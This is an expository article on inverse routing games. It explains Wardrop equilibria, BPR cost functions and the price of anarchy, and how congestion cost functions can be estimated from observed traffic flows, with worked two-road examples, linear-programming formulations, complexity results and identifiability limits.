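# Inverse routing games: estimating congestion cost functions from observed equilibrium traffic flows

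## Routing games and the inverse question

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic in which many travellers share a road network, each traveller picks a route, and each road becomes slower as it fills. Planners use these models to forecast traffic. The forward problem is to compute how traffic will spread across the network, given the demand for travel and the way each road slows down. The inverse problem is to infer from traffic counts how the roads must slow down for drivers to have spread out as they did. *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2013) motivates this kind of inverse problem by noting that the inputs of an equilibrium model are often hard to measure, whereas its output is observable.

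### Networks, demand and cost functions

A road network consists of nodes, which represent junctions, and links, which are directed stretches of road from one node to another. A route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. Demand is the amount of traffic that must travel from a given origin to a given destination during the period under study, such as the morning peak hour. All demand must take some route, and the flow on a link is the sum of the flows on all routes that pass through it.

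The cost function of a link gives its travel cost as a function of its flow. Many papers call this a latency function; *Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook by Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), calls it a link performance function. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links. "Cost" usually means minutes, but Bertsimas and colleagues deliberately leave the word vague so that it can include tolls, the unpleasantness of a road, or some mixture. In the basic model, the cost of a link depends only on its own flow, which is a simplification because traffic on one street can delay traffic on a cross street.

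The most common cost function in practice is the BPR function, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads:

t(x) = t0(1 + α(x/c)^β)

Here x is the flow, t0 the free-flow time (the time on an empty road) and c the capacity. When c is followed by a flow in brackets, as in c₁(x₁), it means a cost function instead. Modellers who do no calibration usually set α = 0.15 and β = 4. With those values, travel time is 15% longer than the free-flow time when a link is at capacity, and 3.4 times the free-flow time when it is at twice its capacity. The formula allows flows above capacity because x represents the number of vehicles trying to use the link, and the extra time represents the queue.

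The default values are meant for use with "practical capacity", an obsolete measure equal to about 80% of the greatest flow a road can sustain. Boyles and colleagues report that modellers often insert the true capacity instead, and so underestimate congestion. At a flow equal to true capacity, the correct calculation gives a delay of about 37% of the free-flow time, while the mistaken one gives 15%. The values that other researchers recommend for use with true capacity range from α = 0.05 and β = 10 for arterial roads to α = 0.83 and β = 5.5 for freeways. So an analyst can't simply look up how traffic slows down on a particular road.

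### Wardrop equilibrium

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop considered how to predict traffic on a planned road. Engineers would guess the speeds on it and then assign every vehicle to the quickest route. But speed depends on flow, so the rerouted traffic invalidates the assumed speeds. Wardrop proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide among routes. Under the first, journey times on all the routes in use are equal, and lower than "those which would be experienced by a single vehicle on any unused route". Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the first quite likely in practice, because traffic might well settle into a state in which no driver gains by switching routes, and called the second the most efficient.

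A flow that meets the first criterion is a Wardrop equilibrium. As a formal condition, each origin–destination pair has a lowest route cost π, and

- every route with positive flow costs exactly π;
- every route with zero flow costs π or more.

The modern version is slightly weaker than Wardrop's wording because it allows an unused route to cost the same as the used ones. It assumes that drivers want the lowest-cost route and know what each route costs. Boyles and colleagues defend both assumptions for commuters, who make the same trip every day, but consider them poor assumptions for the roads around a national park in summer.

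The smallest interesting case has one origin, one destination and two roads between them. Road 1 is short but clogs quickly; road 2 is longer and copes better with traffic:

c₁(x₁) = 10 + x₁ and c₂(x₂) = 16 + 0.5x₂

Let d = x₁ + x₂ be the demand. If d is below 6, everyone takes road 1, because its cost stays below 16, the cost of road 2 when empty. If d is at least 6, the two costs must be equal. Setting 10 + x₁ = 16 + 0.5(d − x₁) gives x₁ = 4 + d/3 and x₂ = 2d/3 − 4. A demand of 12 produces the flows (8, 4), with both roads at a cost of 18. A demand of 18 produces (10, 8) at a cost of 20, and a demand of 24 produces (12, 12) at a cost of 22. These three equilibria serve as data throughout.

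### The potential, and what equilibrium leaves open

With two roads one can equate the costs and solve. On a real network nobody knows in advance which routes will carry traffic, and the equations become unmanageable. In the 1950s the economist Martin Beckmann and colleagues found a way round this, which Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, describe: a Wardrop equilibrium minimises a single function of the link flows, the potential

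Φ(x) = Σ ∫₀^{x_a} c_a(u) du,

where the sum runs over all links a and the minimum is over all flows that serve the demand.

The reason is that moving a tiny amount of traffic ε from one route to another changes the potential by ε times the difference between the new route's cost and the old one's. At a minimum no such move can lower Φ, so no used route costs more than any alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. The converse also holds, because nondecreasing cost functions make Φ convex, so every local minimum is global. In the example, Φ = 10x₁ + x₁²/2 + 16x₂ + x₂²/4. At a demand of 12 this simplifies to 180 + 0.75(x₁ − 8)², which is lowest at x₁ = 8, as before. The potential differs from the total travel cost, since at (8, 4) the potential is 180 and the total cost is 12 × 18 = 216.

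An equivalent condition, called a variational inequality, avoids the integral. If f(x) is the vector of link costs at flow x, then x* is an equilibrium exactly when f(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow x. This means that with link costs held at their equilibrium values, no other routing of the same demand has a lower total cost. The condition still applies when a link's cost depends on flows elsewhere in the network, in which case a potential may not exist.

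If every cost function is strictly increasing, Φ is strictly convex in the link flows and has only one minimum, so the equilibrium link flows are unique, but the route flows generally aren't. Suppose that after taking one of the two roads, drivers choose between an identical second pair. At a demand of 12, the link flows are 8 and 4 on each pair, and all four routes cost 36. But the number of drivers who take road 1 both times can be anything from 4 to 8, with the other three route flows adjusting to match.

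Equilibrium route flows are far from unique on real networks. Bar-Gera and Luzon (2007), in *Non-unique route flow solutions for user-equilibrium assignments*, generated many alternative equilibria for a model of Israel's roads. For almost every origin–destination pair with more than one equilibrium route, they found the split between routes "nearly completely arbitrary". According to *Network Models of Route Choice*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, practical networks can have more than a billion routes in use on some ten thousand links, so the same link flows can arise from many different route flows. It is fairly convenient for the inverse problem that roadside counters record link flows, which the theory does determine uniquely.

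### The price of anarchy

Wardrop's second criterion, the lowest average journey time, generally picks out a different flow. The price of anarchy is the total travel cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any routing could achieve. In the two-road example the best routing always has two units fewer on road 1 than the equilibrium does:

| Demand | Equilibrium flows | Total cost | Best flows | Total cost | Price of anarchy |
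|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (8, 4) | 216 | (6, 6) | 210 | 1.029 |
| 18 | (10, 8) | 360 | (8, 10) | 354 | 1.017 |
| 24 | (12, 12) | 528 | (10, 14) | 522 | 1.011 |

The loss here is slight. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds a third in any network whose cost functions are all straight lines with nonnegative coefficients, and Correa and Stier-Moses prove the same result in a few lines. If cost functions can be arbitrarily steep, the loss has no such limit. Suppose one road has constant cost 1, a parallel road has cost xⁿ, and the demand is 1. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road at a cost of 1, but for large n a planner could bring the total cost close to zero by diverting a small fraction of the traffic to the first. The worst case thus depends on the shape of the cost functions and hardly on the network, so calculating the price of anarchy for an actual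 city requires knowing its cost functions. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) set out to estimate them using traffic data from eastern Massachusetts.

### Fluid traffic and individual drivers

Everything so far treats traffic as a fluid that can be split into any fractions, with each driver too small to affect the costs. Game theorists call such a game nonatomic. An atomic game has a finite number of drivers, each of whom adds noticeably to the congestion. Its equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which no single driver can lower their own cost by switching routes, after accounting for the congestion they would add to the new route.

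If the two roads carry 14 individual drivers, the fluid model's solution of 8⅔ drivers on road 1 is impossible. With 9 drivers on road 1 and 5 on road 2, the costs are 19 and 18.5, but a driver who left road 1 would raise the cost of road 2 to 19 and gain nothing. With 8 and 6, the costs are 18 and 19, and again nobody gains by moving. Both splits are equilibria, so link flows are no longer unique and the two costs need not be equal. The game still has a potential, with the integral for each link replaced by the sum c(1) + c(2) + … + c(x), and both equilibria attain its minimum of 222.5.

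As the number of drivers grows and each one has less effect on traffic, the atomic equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibrium. *Quantifying Congestion Externalities in Road Networks* (Fujishima, Sakai and Takayama, 2025) relies on this result when it sets up a game with finitely many travellers and estimates its parameters using the fluid potential as an approximation. Boyles and colleagues point out that the links planners care about mostly carry hundreds or thousands of vehicles an hour, so fractions of a vehicle hardly matter. From here on, "equilibrium" means Wardrop equilibrium unless stated otherwise.

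### The inverse problem

The forward problem is to compute link flows from cost functions and demand. In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the network but not the cost functions, and has one or more observations, each consisting of link flows and, usually, the demand that produced them. The analyst assumes that each observed flow is a Wardrop equilibrium, chooses a family of cost functions, and looks for the members of that family under which every observed flow is an equilibrium for its demand. Real counts contain errors, and often no member fits exactly, so practical estimators look for an approximate fit.

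In the two-road example, demand is the sum of the flows, but on a network with many origins and destinations, infinitely many demand patterns can match the same link counts. Boyles and colleagues consider demand the hardest input to prepare.

The chosen family of cost functions determines how much has to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues assume that the free-flow time and capacity of every link are known and that one curve relates congestion to delay on all links, so only that curve is unknown. Fujishima and colleagues also assume that the curve is a BPR function, which leaves two unknown numbers, α and β, for the whole network. Lee, Kim and Sohn (2026), in *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer*, instead give every link its own α and β. They try to estimate the resulting 152 unknowns from counts on 58 links of the Sioux Falls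 network, a standard test case with 24 nodes and 76 links. For the running example, the natural family is a straight line for each road, with four unknown numbers in total. No amount of observed flow data can determine all four, partly because adding the same amount to both roads' costs changes nobody's route.

Why want the costs at all, if the flows are already in hand? Mostly because people want to know about flows that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a city widens road 2, so that its cost becomes 16 + 0.25x₂, while demand stays at 18. If drivers stayed put, road 1 would still cost 20 and road 2 would drop to 18. They won't stay put, and the new equilibrium is (8.4, 9.6) with both roads at 18.4. No count made before the widening contains those numbers; they come from the cost functions. Tolls are another reason. A charge of 3 on road 1 moves the equilibrium to the best flows in the table,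 at all three demands, and an analyst who knows the two cost functions can work that out at a desk. (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, show that repeated experiments with tolls can sometimes replace this knowledge.)

In the 1960s, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a paradox in which adding a road lengthens every driver's trip. In the textbook version, six vehicles split evenly between two routes, and each takes 83 minutes. The city then adds a link that connects the two routes halfway. Drivers switch to it one after another to shorten their own trips, and at the new equilibrium every trip takes 92 minutes. Whether a new link helps or harms depends on the cost functions, which is why Bertsimas and colleagues warn that errors in estimating them can have "severe and counterintuitive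 effects".

A more direct way to learn a cost function is to measure travel times at different flows and fit a curve. *Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025), for example, takes pairs of flow and average travel time for each link from a traffic simulator, then uses least squares to estimate the link's free-flow time, its capacity and the two shape parameters of a BPR function. This procedure handles each link separately and needs no assumption about how drivers choose routes. Boyles and colleagues call estimation from observed conditions on each link the gold standard, but explain that planners seldom achieve it because a metropolitan network has tens of thousands of links, many without sensors, and measurements scatter widely in congested traffic. Sensors also count only the vehicles that get through, not those still waiting in the queue. This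 last difficulty affects the inverse problem equally, since it uses the same counts.

The inverse problem does not use travel times. Lee and colleagues describe their calibration as a search for parameters whose equilibrium flows match the counts, "instead of directly fitting link travel time functions". The estimated quantity also differs slightly from travel time, because route choices reflect everything drivers weigh up, including tolls and discomfort. However, the evidence is indirect. An analyst with travel times for road 1 would have the points (8, 18), (10, 20) and (12, 22), and could read off the line 10 + x₁. An analyst with flows alone knows only that the two roads have equal costs in each observation, so c₁(8) = c₂(4), c₁(10) = c₂(8) and c₁(12) = c₂(12).

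## What an observed equilibrium says about costs

Because drivers use both roads at a demand of 12, c₁(8) = c₂(4). An analyst who assumes straight-line costs, c₁(x₁) = a₁ + b₁x₁ and c₂(x₂) = a₂ + b₂x₂, can write this as

a₁ + 8b₁ = a₂ + 4b₂.

The true values (a₁ = 10, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 16, b₂ = 0.5) satisfy the equation, but so do infinitely many others.

The analyst learns less from an unused road. At a demand of 5, everyone takes road 1, which shows only that switching to road 2 would not have lowered any driver's cost, so a₁ + 5b₁ ≤ a₂. The slope b₂ does not appear because road 2 carried no traffic. In general, if drivers between one origin and one destination use k routes, the analyst gets k − 1 equations, plus one inequality for each unused route.

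These constraints are linear in the four unknowns, which makes them easy to handle. They can stay linear even when the cost functions aren't straight lines because, as Bertsimas and colleagues point out, the observed flows are data, so a term such as (x/c)⁴ is a number in the constraint. For example, a link with a BPR cost function, a known capacity of 10 and β = 4 costs t0 + 0.4096·t0α at a flow of 8, which is linear if t0 and the product t0α are treated as the two unknowns. *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets up the Sioux Falls network this way, with known capacities, a known exponent and two unknown coefficients per link. If β is also unknown, the cost contains 0.8^β and the constraint is no longer linear.

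The consistent set contains every parameter vector that satisfies all the constraints. When the constraints are linear, any weighted average of two consistent vectors is also consistent, and so is any positive multiple of one. Cui and colleagues describe the set as a convex cone. Further observations can remove points from the set but cannot add any.

To draw the set for the two roads, let b₁ = 1, which sets the unit of cost, and let Δ = a₂ − a₁, since only the difference between the free-flow costs affects route choice. The observation (8, 4) then restricts b₂ and Δ to the line Δ = 8 − 4b₂, and the observation (10, 8) restricts them to Δ = 10 − 8b₂. The two lines cross at the true values, b₂ = 0.5 and Δ = 6, and the line from (12, 12) passes through the same point.

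### Networks with many routes

Real networks have too many routes to compare one by one, and link counts leave the route flows open. Bertsimas and colleagues get round both difficulties with linear programming duality. For roads, the method amounts to giving each node a label for each origin, which stands for the lowest cost of reaching the node from there. The origin's own label is zero. The observed flow is an equilibrium if and only if there are labels such that

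- for every link from node i to node j, the label of j is at most the label of i plus the cost of the link at its observed flow;
- the total travel cost on all links equals the sum, over all origin–destination pairs, of demand times the label of the destination.

The inequalities guarantee that no route costs less than the label of its destination. The totals can therefore match only if the cost of every traveller's route equals that label, so everyone is on a minimum-cost route. With two roads, there is one label y to find, and the conditions y ≤ c₁(8), y ≤ c₂(4) and 8c₁(8) + 4c₂(4) = 12y together imply that c₁(8) = c₂(4) = y.

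The labels are extra unknowns, but all the constraints remain linear. If every node of the Sioux Falls network is an origin, one observation produces 24 × 76 = 1,824 inequalities and one equation, which is a small problem for a modern solver. Cui and colleagues write a separate inequality for every feasible flow. They left the estimator of Bertsimas and colleagues out of their traffic experiment, saying it would need infinitely many constraints, but the dual form needs only finitely many.

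### Twelve drivers

When the number of drivers is finite, the equations disappear. Suppose 12 individual drivers split 8 and 4. A driver on road 1 pays c₁(8). By moving to road 2 this driver would become the fifth car there and pay c₂(5), not c₂(4). The split is a Nash equilibrium if nobody gains by such a move:

c₁(8) ≤ c₂(5) and c₂(4) ≤ c₁(9).

With b₁ = 1 these become

8 − 5b₂ ≤ Δ ≤ 9 − 4b₂.

The consistent set is now a band that contains the line from the fluid model. At b₂ = 0.5, the band extends from Δ = 5.5 to Δ = 7, which includes the true value of 6.

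The width of the band, 1 + b₂, comes entirely from one driver's effect on the roads. If 120 drivers split 80 and 40, and each adds only a tenth as much to congestion, the band at b₂ = 0.5 narrows to between 5.95 and 6.1. The corresponding result for the forward problem is that atomic equilibria converge to Wardrop equilibria, which Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) prove in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, even for equilibria in which drivers randomise. So for a busy road, the equation closely approximates the pair of inequalities.

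The three running observations are also equilibria for individual drivers, and each yields its own band:

| Drivers | Split | Lower limit on Δ | Upper limit on Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (8, 4) | 8 − 5b₂ | 9 − 4b₂ |
| 18 | (10, 8) | 10 − 9b₂ | 11 − 8b₂ |
| 24 | (12, 12) | 12 − 13b₂ | 13 − 12b₂ |

The three bands overlap in a quadrilateral with corners (b₂, Δ) at roughly (0.33, 7.67), (0.5, 7), (0.71, 4.43) and (0.5, 5.5). The fluid model determines both numbers exactly, but treating the same counts as individual drivers only narrows b₂ to between 1/3 and 5/7.

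Multiple equilibria at the same demand do not hinder estimation, and observing more than one can help. The 14 drivers of the earlier example could split 9–5 or 8–6. The 9–5 split implies that c₁(9) ≤ c₂(6), because no driver on road 1 wants to move. The 8–6 split implies that c₂(6) ≤ c₁(9), because no driver on road 2 wants to move. Together they imply that c₁(9) = c₂(6), which narrows the band to a line. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) makes a related observation about games in general. The set of parameters that explain a given equilibrium can be convex even when the set of equilibria is not. In the example, the costs consistent with each split form an unbroken band even though the splits themselves are isolated points.

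### Kuleshov and Schrijvers's linear program

*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows how to derive such inequalities for a wide range of games with many players, including cases where the players randomise. The later paper by Cui and colleagues has the same main title.

The obstacle is the number of utilities to estimate. A game assigns every player a utility (here, minus the travel cost) for each joint action, which is a list of every player's choice. Twelve drivers choosing between two roads have 2¹² = 4,096 joint actions, and each new driver doubles that number. But a driver's cost depends only on the road taken and the number of cars on it, so two roads with loads from 1 to 12 have only 24 costs. Game theorists call a game succinct if a small number of parameters determine all its utilities.

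In a linear succinct game the relation between parameters and utilities has the form

uᵢ = Oᵢvᵢ.

The vector vᵢ lists the value to player i of each possible outcome. The outcome matrix Oᵢ has a row for each joint action and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where the joint action produces the outcome and a 0 elsewhere. In a congestion game, an outcome is a pair of a link and a load. If a driver and seven others take road 1, the driver's row for that joint action has a single 1, in the column for (road 1, load 8). On a larger network, a route of three links would put three 1s in the row. Kuleshov and Schrijvers allow values to differ between players, so for congestion games they add the constraint that all players have the same values.

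The observed behaviour is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution p over joint actions. One can picture a navigation service that draws a joint action from p and tells each driver only their own route. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no driver expects to gain by disobeying while everyone else obeys. For every player i and every pair of actions j and k, this requires

Σ p(j, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(j, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ),

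where the sums run over the actions a₋ᵢ of all other players. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which players choose independently, and a single observed split puts all the probability on one joint action. For fluid traffic the wider concept adds nothing, because correlated and Nash equilibria coincide, as *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes.

In matrix form the condition is pᵀCOv ≥ 0, where C is a matrix that compares the utilities of actions j and k. Both C and O have a row for each of the 4,096 joint actions, but pᵀCO has only 24 entries, one for each outcome. If players choose independently, each entry is, up to a common factor, the probability of the outcome when player i plays j minus its probability when player i plays k. So the linear program stays small as long as one can calculate these probabilities without going through all the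 joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers call this requirement the equilibrium summation property. It holds if, given a player's own action, an algorithm can find the probability of any outcome in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the size of the game. If p is a mixture of several distributions with independent choices, the algorithm handles each in turn and adds the results.

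Congestion games have the property. The probability that a driver on a given link experiences load L is the probability that exactly L − 1 others use the link, which one can compute by adding the other drivers one at a time. If the next driver uses the link with probability q, the probability of n users becomes (1 − q) times the old probability of n users, plus q times the old probability of n − 1. For eleven other drivers, this takes about a hundred updates instead of a sum over 2,048 cases.

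Suppose each of the 12 drivers independently takes road 1 with probability 2/3, which is a Nash equilibrium of the running example. A driver on road 1 expects 7⅓ others there and a cost of 10 + 8⅓ = 18⅓. A driver on road 2 expects 3⅔ others there and a cost of 16 + 0.5 × 4⅔ = 18⅓. Because drivers take either road with positive probability, the two expected costs must be equal, which gives an equation instead of an inequality. The equation involves all 24 costs, whereas a single 8–4 split involves only four. Each cost has its own weight, which for c₁(8) is 0.238, the probability that exactly seven of the eleven others choose road 1. For straight lines with b₁ = 1, the equation is Δ = 25/3 − (14/3)b₂, so knowing the drivers' probabilities narrows the band to a line, and the true point again lies on it.

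The complete program minimises a function of v subject to all these inequalities and a normalisation. With a constant objective, solving it either finds values that satisfy the constraints or shows that none exist. If the analyst has observed several games, perhaps on days when different roads were closed, the program includes the constraints from all of them.

The normalisation is necessary because, if every road has zero cost at every load, no driver can gain by moving and any behaviour is an equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this solution by requiring the values to sum to 1. But setting each of the 24 costs to 1/24 also meets this requirement, and it is nearly as useless because drivers are still indifferent between the roads. Kuleshov and Schrijvers notice the same problem for graphical games, a class in which each player's utility depends only on their neighbours in a graph,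 and propose choosing the nonnegative values with the greatest entropy. That can't work, because equal values have the greatest entropy. In the two-road example, setting b₁ = 1 rules out both zero and constant costs. A normalisation can only remove trivial solutions and fix a scale, and Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) warn in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* that a model can still predict perfectly with the wrong parameters.

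The linear program is polynomial in the number of players and actions, but on a road network each action is an entire route. Node labels can again replace a list of every route for an observed split, because a driver's best alternative is a shortest path computed with one extra car on each link outside the driver's current route.

### Why rationalising can be easier than computing

Rationalising an equilibrium means finding costs that explain it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers conclude that this is computationally easier than finding a Nash equilibrium from known costs. This is because the expression pᵀCOv is linear in the behaviour p and in the values v separately, so if either is known, the constraints on the other are linear. Correlated equilibria are easy to compute from known values for the same reason. A Nash equilibrium, however, also requires p to be a product of the players' independent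 probabilities, which makes the constraints nonlinear when those probabilities are unknown.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for roads. If drivers switch routes one at a time whenever they can save time, every switch lowers the potential, so the process must end at an equilibrium, but it may take an astronomical number of switches. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, recount that Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding an equilibrium without randomisation is complete for PLS, a class of local search problems, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, showed that the problem remains hard in general congestion games, where players choose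 arbitrary sets of resources, even if players can randomise, which gives an algorithm more equilibria to look for. Anagnostides and colleagues extended this result to networks in which the cost of each link is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Their problem is complete for CLS, the continuous counterpart of local search, which is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

An inverse analyst doesn't need to do this search, because the drivers have already done it. But if a computer can't find an equilibrium in reasonable time, perhaps drivers can't either, and Kuleshov and Schrijvers remark that Nash equilibrium may be a poor description of human behaviour for this reason. The hardness results concern the worst case, and they don't apply to fluid traffic with nondecreasing costs, where finding the equilibrium means minimising the convex potential Φ. So for Wardrop equilibria,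 finding the equilibrium from the costs and estimating the costs from the equilibrium are both manageable.

The inverse problem is easy only in the form that Kuleshov and Schrijvers pose, where the observed behaviour must be an equilibrium but need not be the only one. If the observations must be the game's only Nash equilibria, deciding whether any suitable utilities exist is NP-hard, according to a proof cited in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013). NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

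### Unknown structure

Now suppose the count is (12, 0) on a day when road 2 may have been closed. If it was open, Δ must be at least 12. Together with the earlier observation (8, 4), this would require b₂ ≤ −1, meaning that road 2 would get faster as traffic increased. The analyst can therefore conclude that the road was closed. Each case is an easy linear program, but the number of cases doubles with each uncertain day, reaching about a billion for thirty days.

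Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring utilities in graphical games is NP-hard when the structure of each game must also be inferred, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. In this problem, the analyst observes several games, has a list of candidate structures for each, and must find a structure for every game together with one set of utilities that explains all the behaviour. The proof translates 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-hard, into this problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

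The translation creates one player for each variable, with the actions "true" and "false", and one extra player with only one action. Each clause becomes an observed game in which the three players whose variables occur in the clause play the actions that would satisfy it. The analyst doesn't know which of the three is linked to the extra player, so there are three candidate graphs.

The observations also show every variable's player choosing "true" in one game where the variable doesn't occur and "false" in another such game. The player can't be linked in either game, so an unlinked player must be indifferent between the two actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player with a choice to have a preference in some situation, and the only situation left is being linked, so a linked player must strictly prefer one action. No player can therefore be linked in one game while playing "true"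 and in another while playing "false". Picking a graph for each clause then amounts to picking a statement in it to make true, without contradicting the picks for other clauses. Utilities and graphs that explain all the games exist exactly when the clauses have a satisfying assignment, so a fast method for the inverse problem would also solve 3-SAT.

The same instance becomes easy if the correct graphs are given. The proof therefore shows that linear constraints make the problem easy only when the structure is known in advance. It concerns graphical games, so it doesn't settle whether road networks with unknown closures are equally hard.

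### When no costs fit

Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that an experimenter can test a behavioural model by checking whether any utilities fit the data. If none do, something in the model or the data is wrong, though it is harder to work out what.

Suppose the detectors record (11, 7) instead of (10, 8) at a demand of 18, while the other two observations are correct. In the fluid model, (8, 4) and (11, 7) imply b₂ = 1 and Δ = 4. But at b₂ = 1, the observation (12, 12) requires Δ = 0, so no straight-line cost functions fit all three observations. An analyst with only the first two observations would have found a perfect fit and no sign of the error.

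For individual drivers, the result is more misleading. The three bands still meet, but only at the point b₂ = 0.5, Δ = 7. Miscounting one driver has shrunk the quadrilateral to a single, incorrect point. An analyst who judged accuracy by the size of the set would be most confident when the data were worst.

The same three observations could have arisen without a miscount. Road 2 might have reopened the week before, and some drivers might not yet have returned to it. Then (11, 7) would be the real flow but not an equilibrium. Or the drivers might have been in equilibrium, but with cost functions that weren't straight lines. Two rising curves can satisfy c₁(8) = c₂(4), c₁(11) = c₂(7) and c₁(12) = c₂(12). Nothing in the counts favours one of these explanations over the others. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) makes the same point about games generally. Once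 trivial utilities are excluded, there may be no utilities that fit the observed behaviour, because the players are imperfect or because the model only approximates the world they act in.

When no cost functions in a family explain the observed flows, a more flexible family will often contain some that do. If road 2 really costs 16 + x₂²/8, the equilibria include (8, 4), (14, 8) and (24, 12). No pair of straight lines explains all three, although the counts are exact and every driver is on a cheapest route. Adding a squared term makes it possible to fit them all. But a family that can fit almost any flows provides little test of the model.

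Some data cannot be fitted by increasing cost functions, whichever family of curves the analyst chooses. Suppose the counts on two roads are (8, 4) on one day and (10, 3) on another. If both roads slow down as they fill, c₁(10) is greater than c₁(8), and c₂(3) is less than c₂(4). Yet equilibrium requires c₁(8) = c₂(4) and c₁(10) = c₂(3), which is impossible. Either a count is wrong, or traffic was out of equilibrium on at least one of the days, or the costs changed between them, for example because it rained or a lane closed.

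## Which cost functions cannot be told apart

If one set of cost functions fits the counts, many others usually fit them equally well. Two sets of cost functions are observationally equivalent if they produce the same equilibrium flows in every situation observed. A parameter is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent sets of the assumed form. So whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what the analyst has observed and which cost functions the analyst allows.

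In *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a statistical version of the definition for a model of commuters who revise their routes from day to day. Their model is identifiable if no two parameter values assign the same probability to every possible record of choices. If two values do, they point out, no amount of data and no estimation method can tell them apart. Counting the same traffic on a hundred more mornings would reduce random error, but observationally equivalent cost functions would still fit the average counts equally well.

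In the two-road example with straight-line cost functions and b₁ set to 1, the observations (8, 4) and (10, 8) gave b₂ = 0.5 and a₂ − a₁ = 6. Without that choice of unit, they determine only two ratios, b₂/b₁ = 0.5 and (a₂ − a₁)/b₁ = 6, which are not enough to fix all four parameters. Any a₁ and any positive b₁ fit the observations, as long as b₂ = 0.5b₁ and a₂ = a₁ + 6b₁.

Further demands don't help. When both roads carry traffic, the equilibrium flow on road 1 is

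x₁ = [(a₂ − a₁)/b₁ + (b₂/b₁)d] / (1 + b₂/b₁),

which contains the same two ratios and nothing else. With 6 and 0.5 it becomes 4 + d/3, as before. The demand at which road 2 comes into use is (a₂ − a₁)/b₁ = 6, again one of the two ratios.

Every pair of cost functions in this table makes the two roads equally costly at all three running observations:

| Road 1 | Road 2 | Cost at (8, 4) | Cost at (10, 8) | Cost at (12, 12) |
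|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + x₁ | 16 + 0.5x₂ | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 20 + 2x₁ | 32 + x₂ | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| 3 + x₁ | 9 + 0.5x₂ | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| 5 + 3x₁ | 23 + 1.5x₂ | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| (10 + x₁)² | (16 + 0.5x₂)² | 324 | 400 | 484 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

### The unit of cost and a constant for each node

Doubling both costs, as in 20 + 2x₁ and 32 + x₂, does not change any equilibrium. Multiplying every link cost by a positive number k multiplies every route cost by k, so the lowest-cost routes stay the same. This holds for any network and any shape of cost function, whether traffic is modelled as individual drivers or as a fluid. It is one reason the linear program of Kuleshov and Schrijvers needs a normalisation.

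A similar difficulty arises in models where drivers choose imperfectly. In a logit model, the probability of taking a route is proportional to e^(−θ × cost), where θ measures how sensitive drivers are to cost. Halving θ and doubling all costs leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wu and colleagues take the costs as given and estimate θ together with how fast drivers learn. Even then, the two estimates are strongly correlated, because a higher θ can offset a smaller perceived difference in cost.

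Constants can also move between links. Give each node i any number hᵢ, and change the cost of every link from i to j by hⱼ − hᵢ. On a route from A through B and C to D the changes add up to

(h_B − h_A) + (h_C − h_B) + (h_D − h_C) = h_D − h_A.

Along any route, each intermediate node's value is added once and subtracted once, so only the values at the two ends remain. The costs of all routes from A to D therefore change by the same amount, and no driver has a reason to switch. In the two-road example, assigning −7 to the destination and 0 to the origin changes the true costs to 3 + x₁ and 9 + 0.5x₂.

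Adding the same number to every h leaves every link cost unchanged. In a connected network this is the only redundancy, because link costs stay unchanged only if neighbouring nodes have the same h, which makes h the same at every node. A connected network with n nodes therefore has n − 1 constants that can't be determined from flows. The Sioux Falls network has 24 nodes, so 23 of its 76 free-flow costs are free to vary in this sense.

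More origins and destinations don't remove this ambiguity. In the earlier network, drivers choose between two roads and then between an identical second pair. Adding 5 to the cost of both roads in the first pair and subtracting 5 from both in the second leaves the total cost unchanged for drivers who make the whole journey. For drivers who stop halfway, both roads cost 5 more, and for those who start there, both cost 5 less, so neither group changes its route. The analyst can rule out negative costs, but here that only limits the subtraction to 10, the lower of the two roads' free-flow costs.

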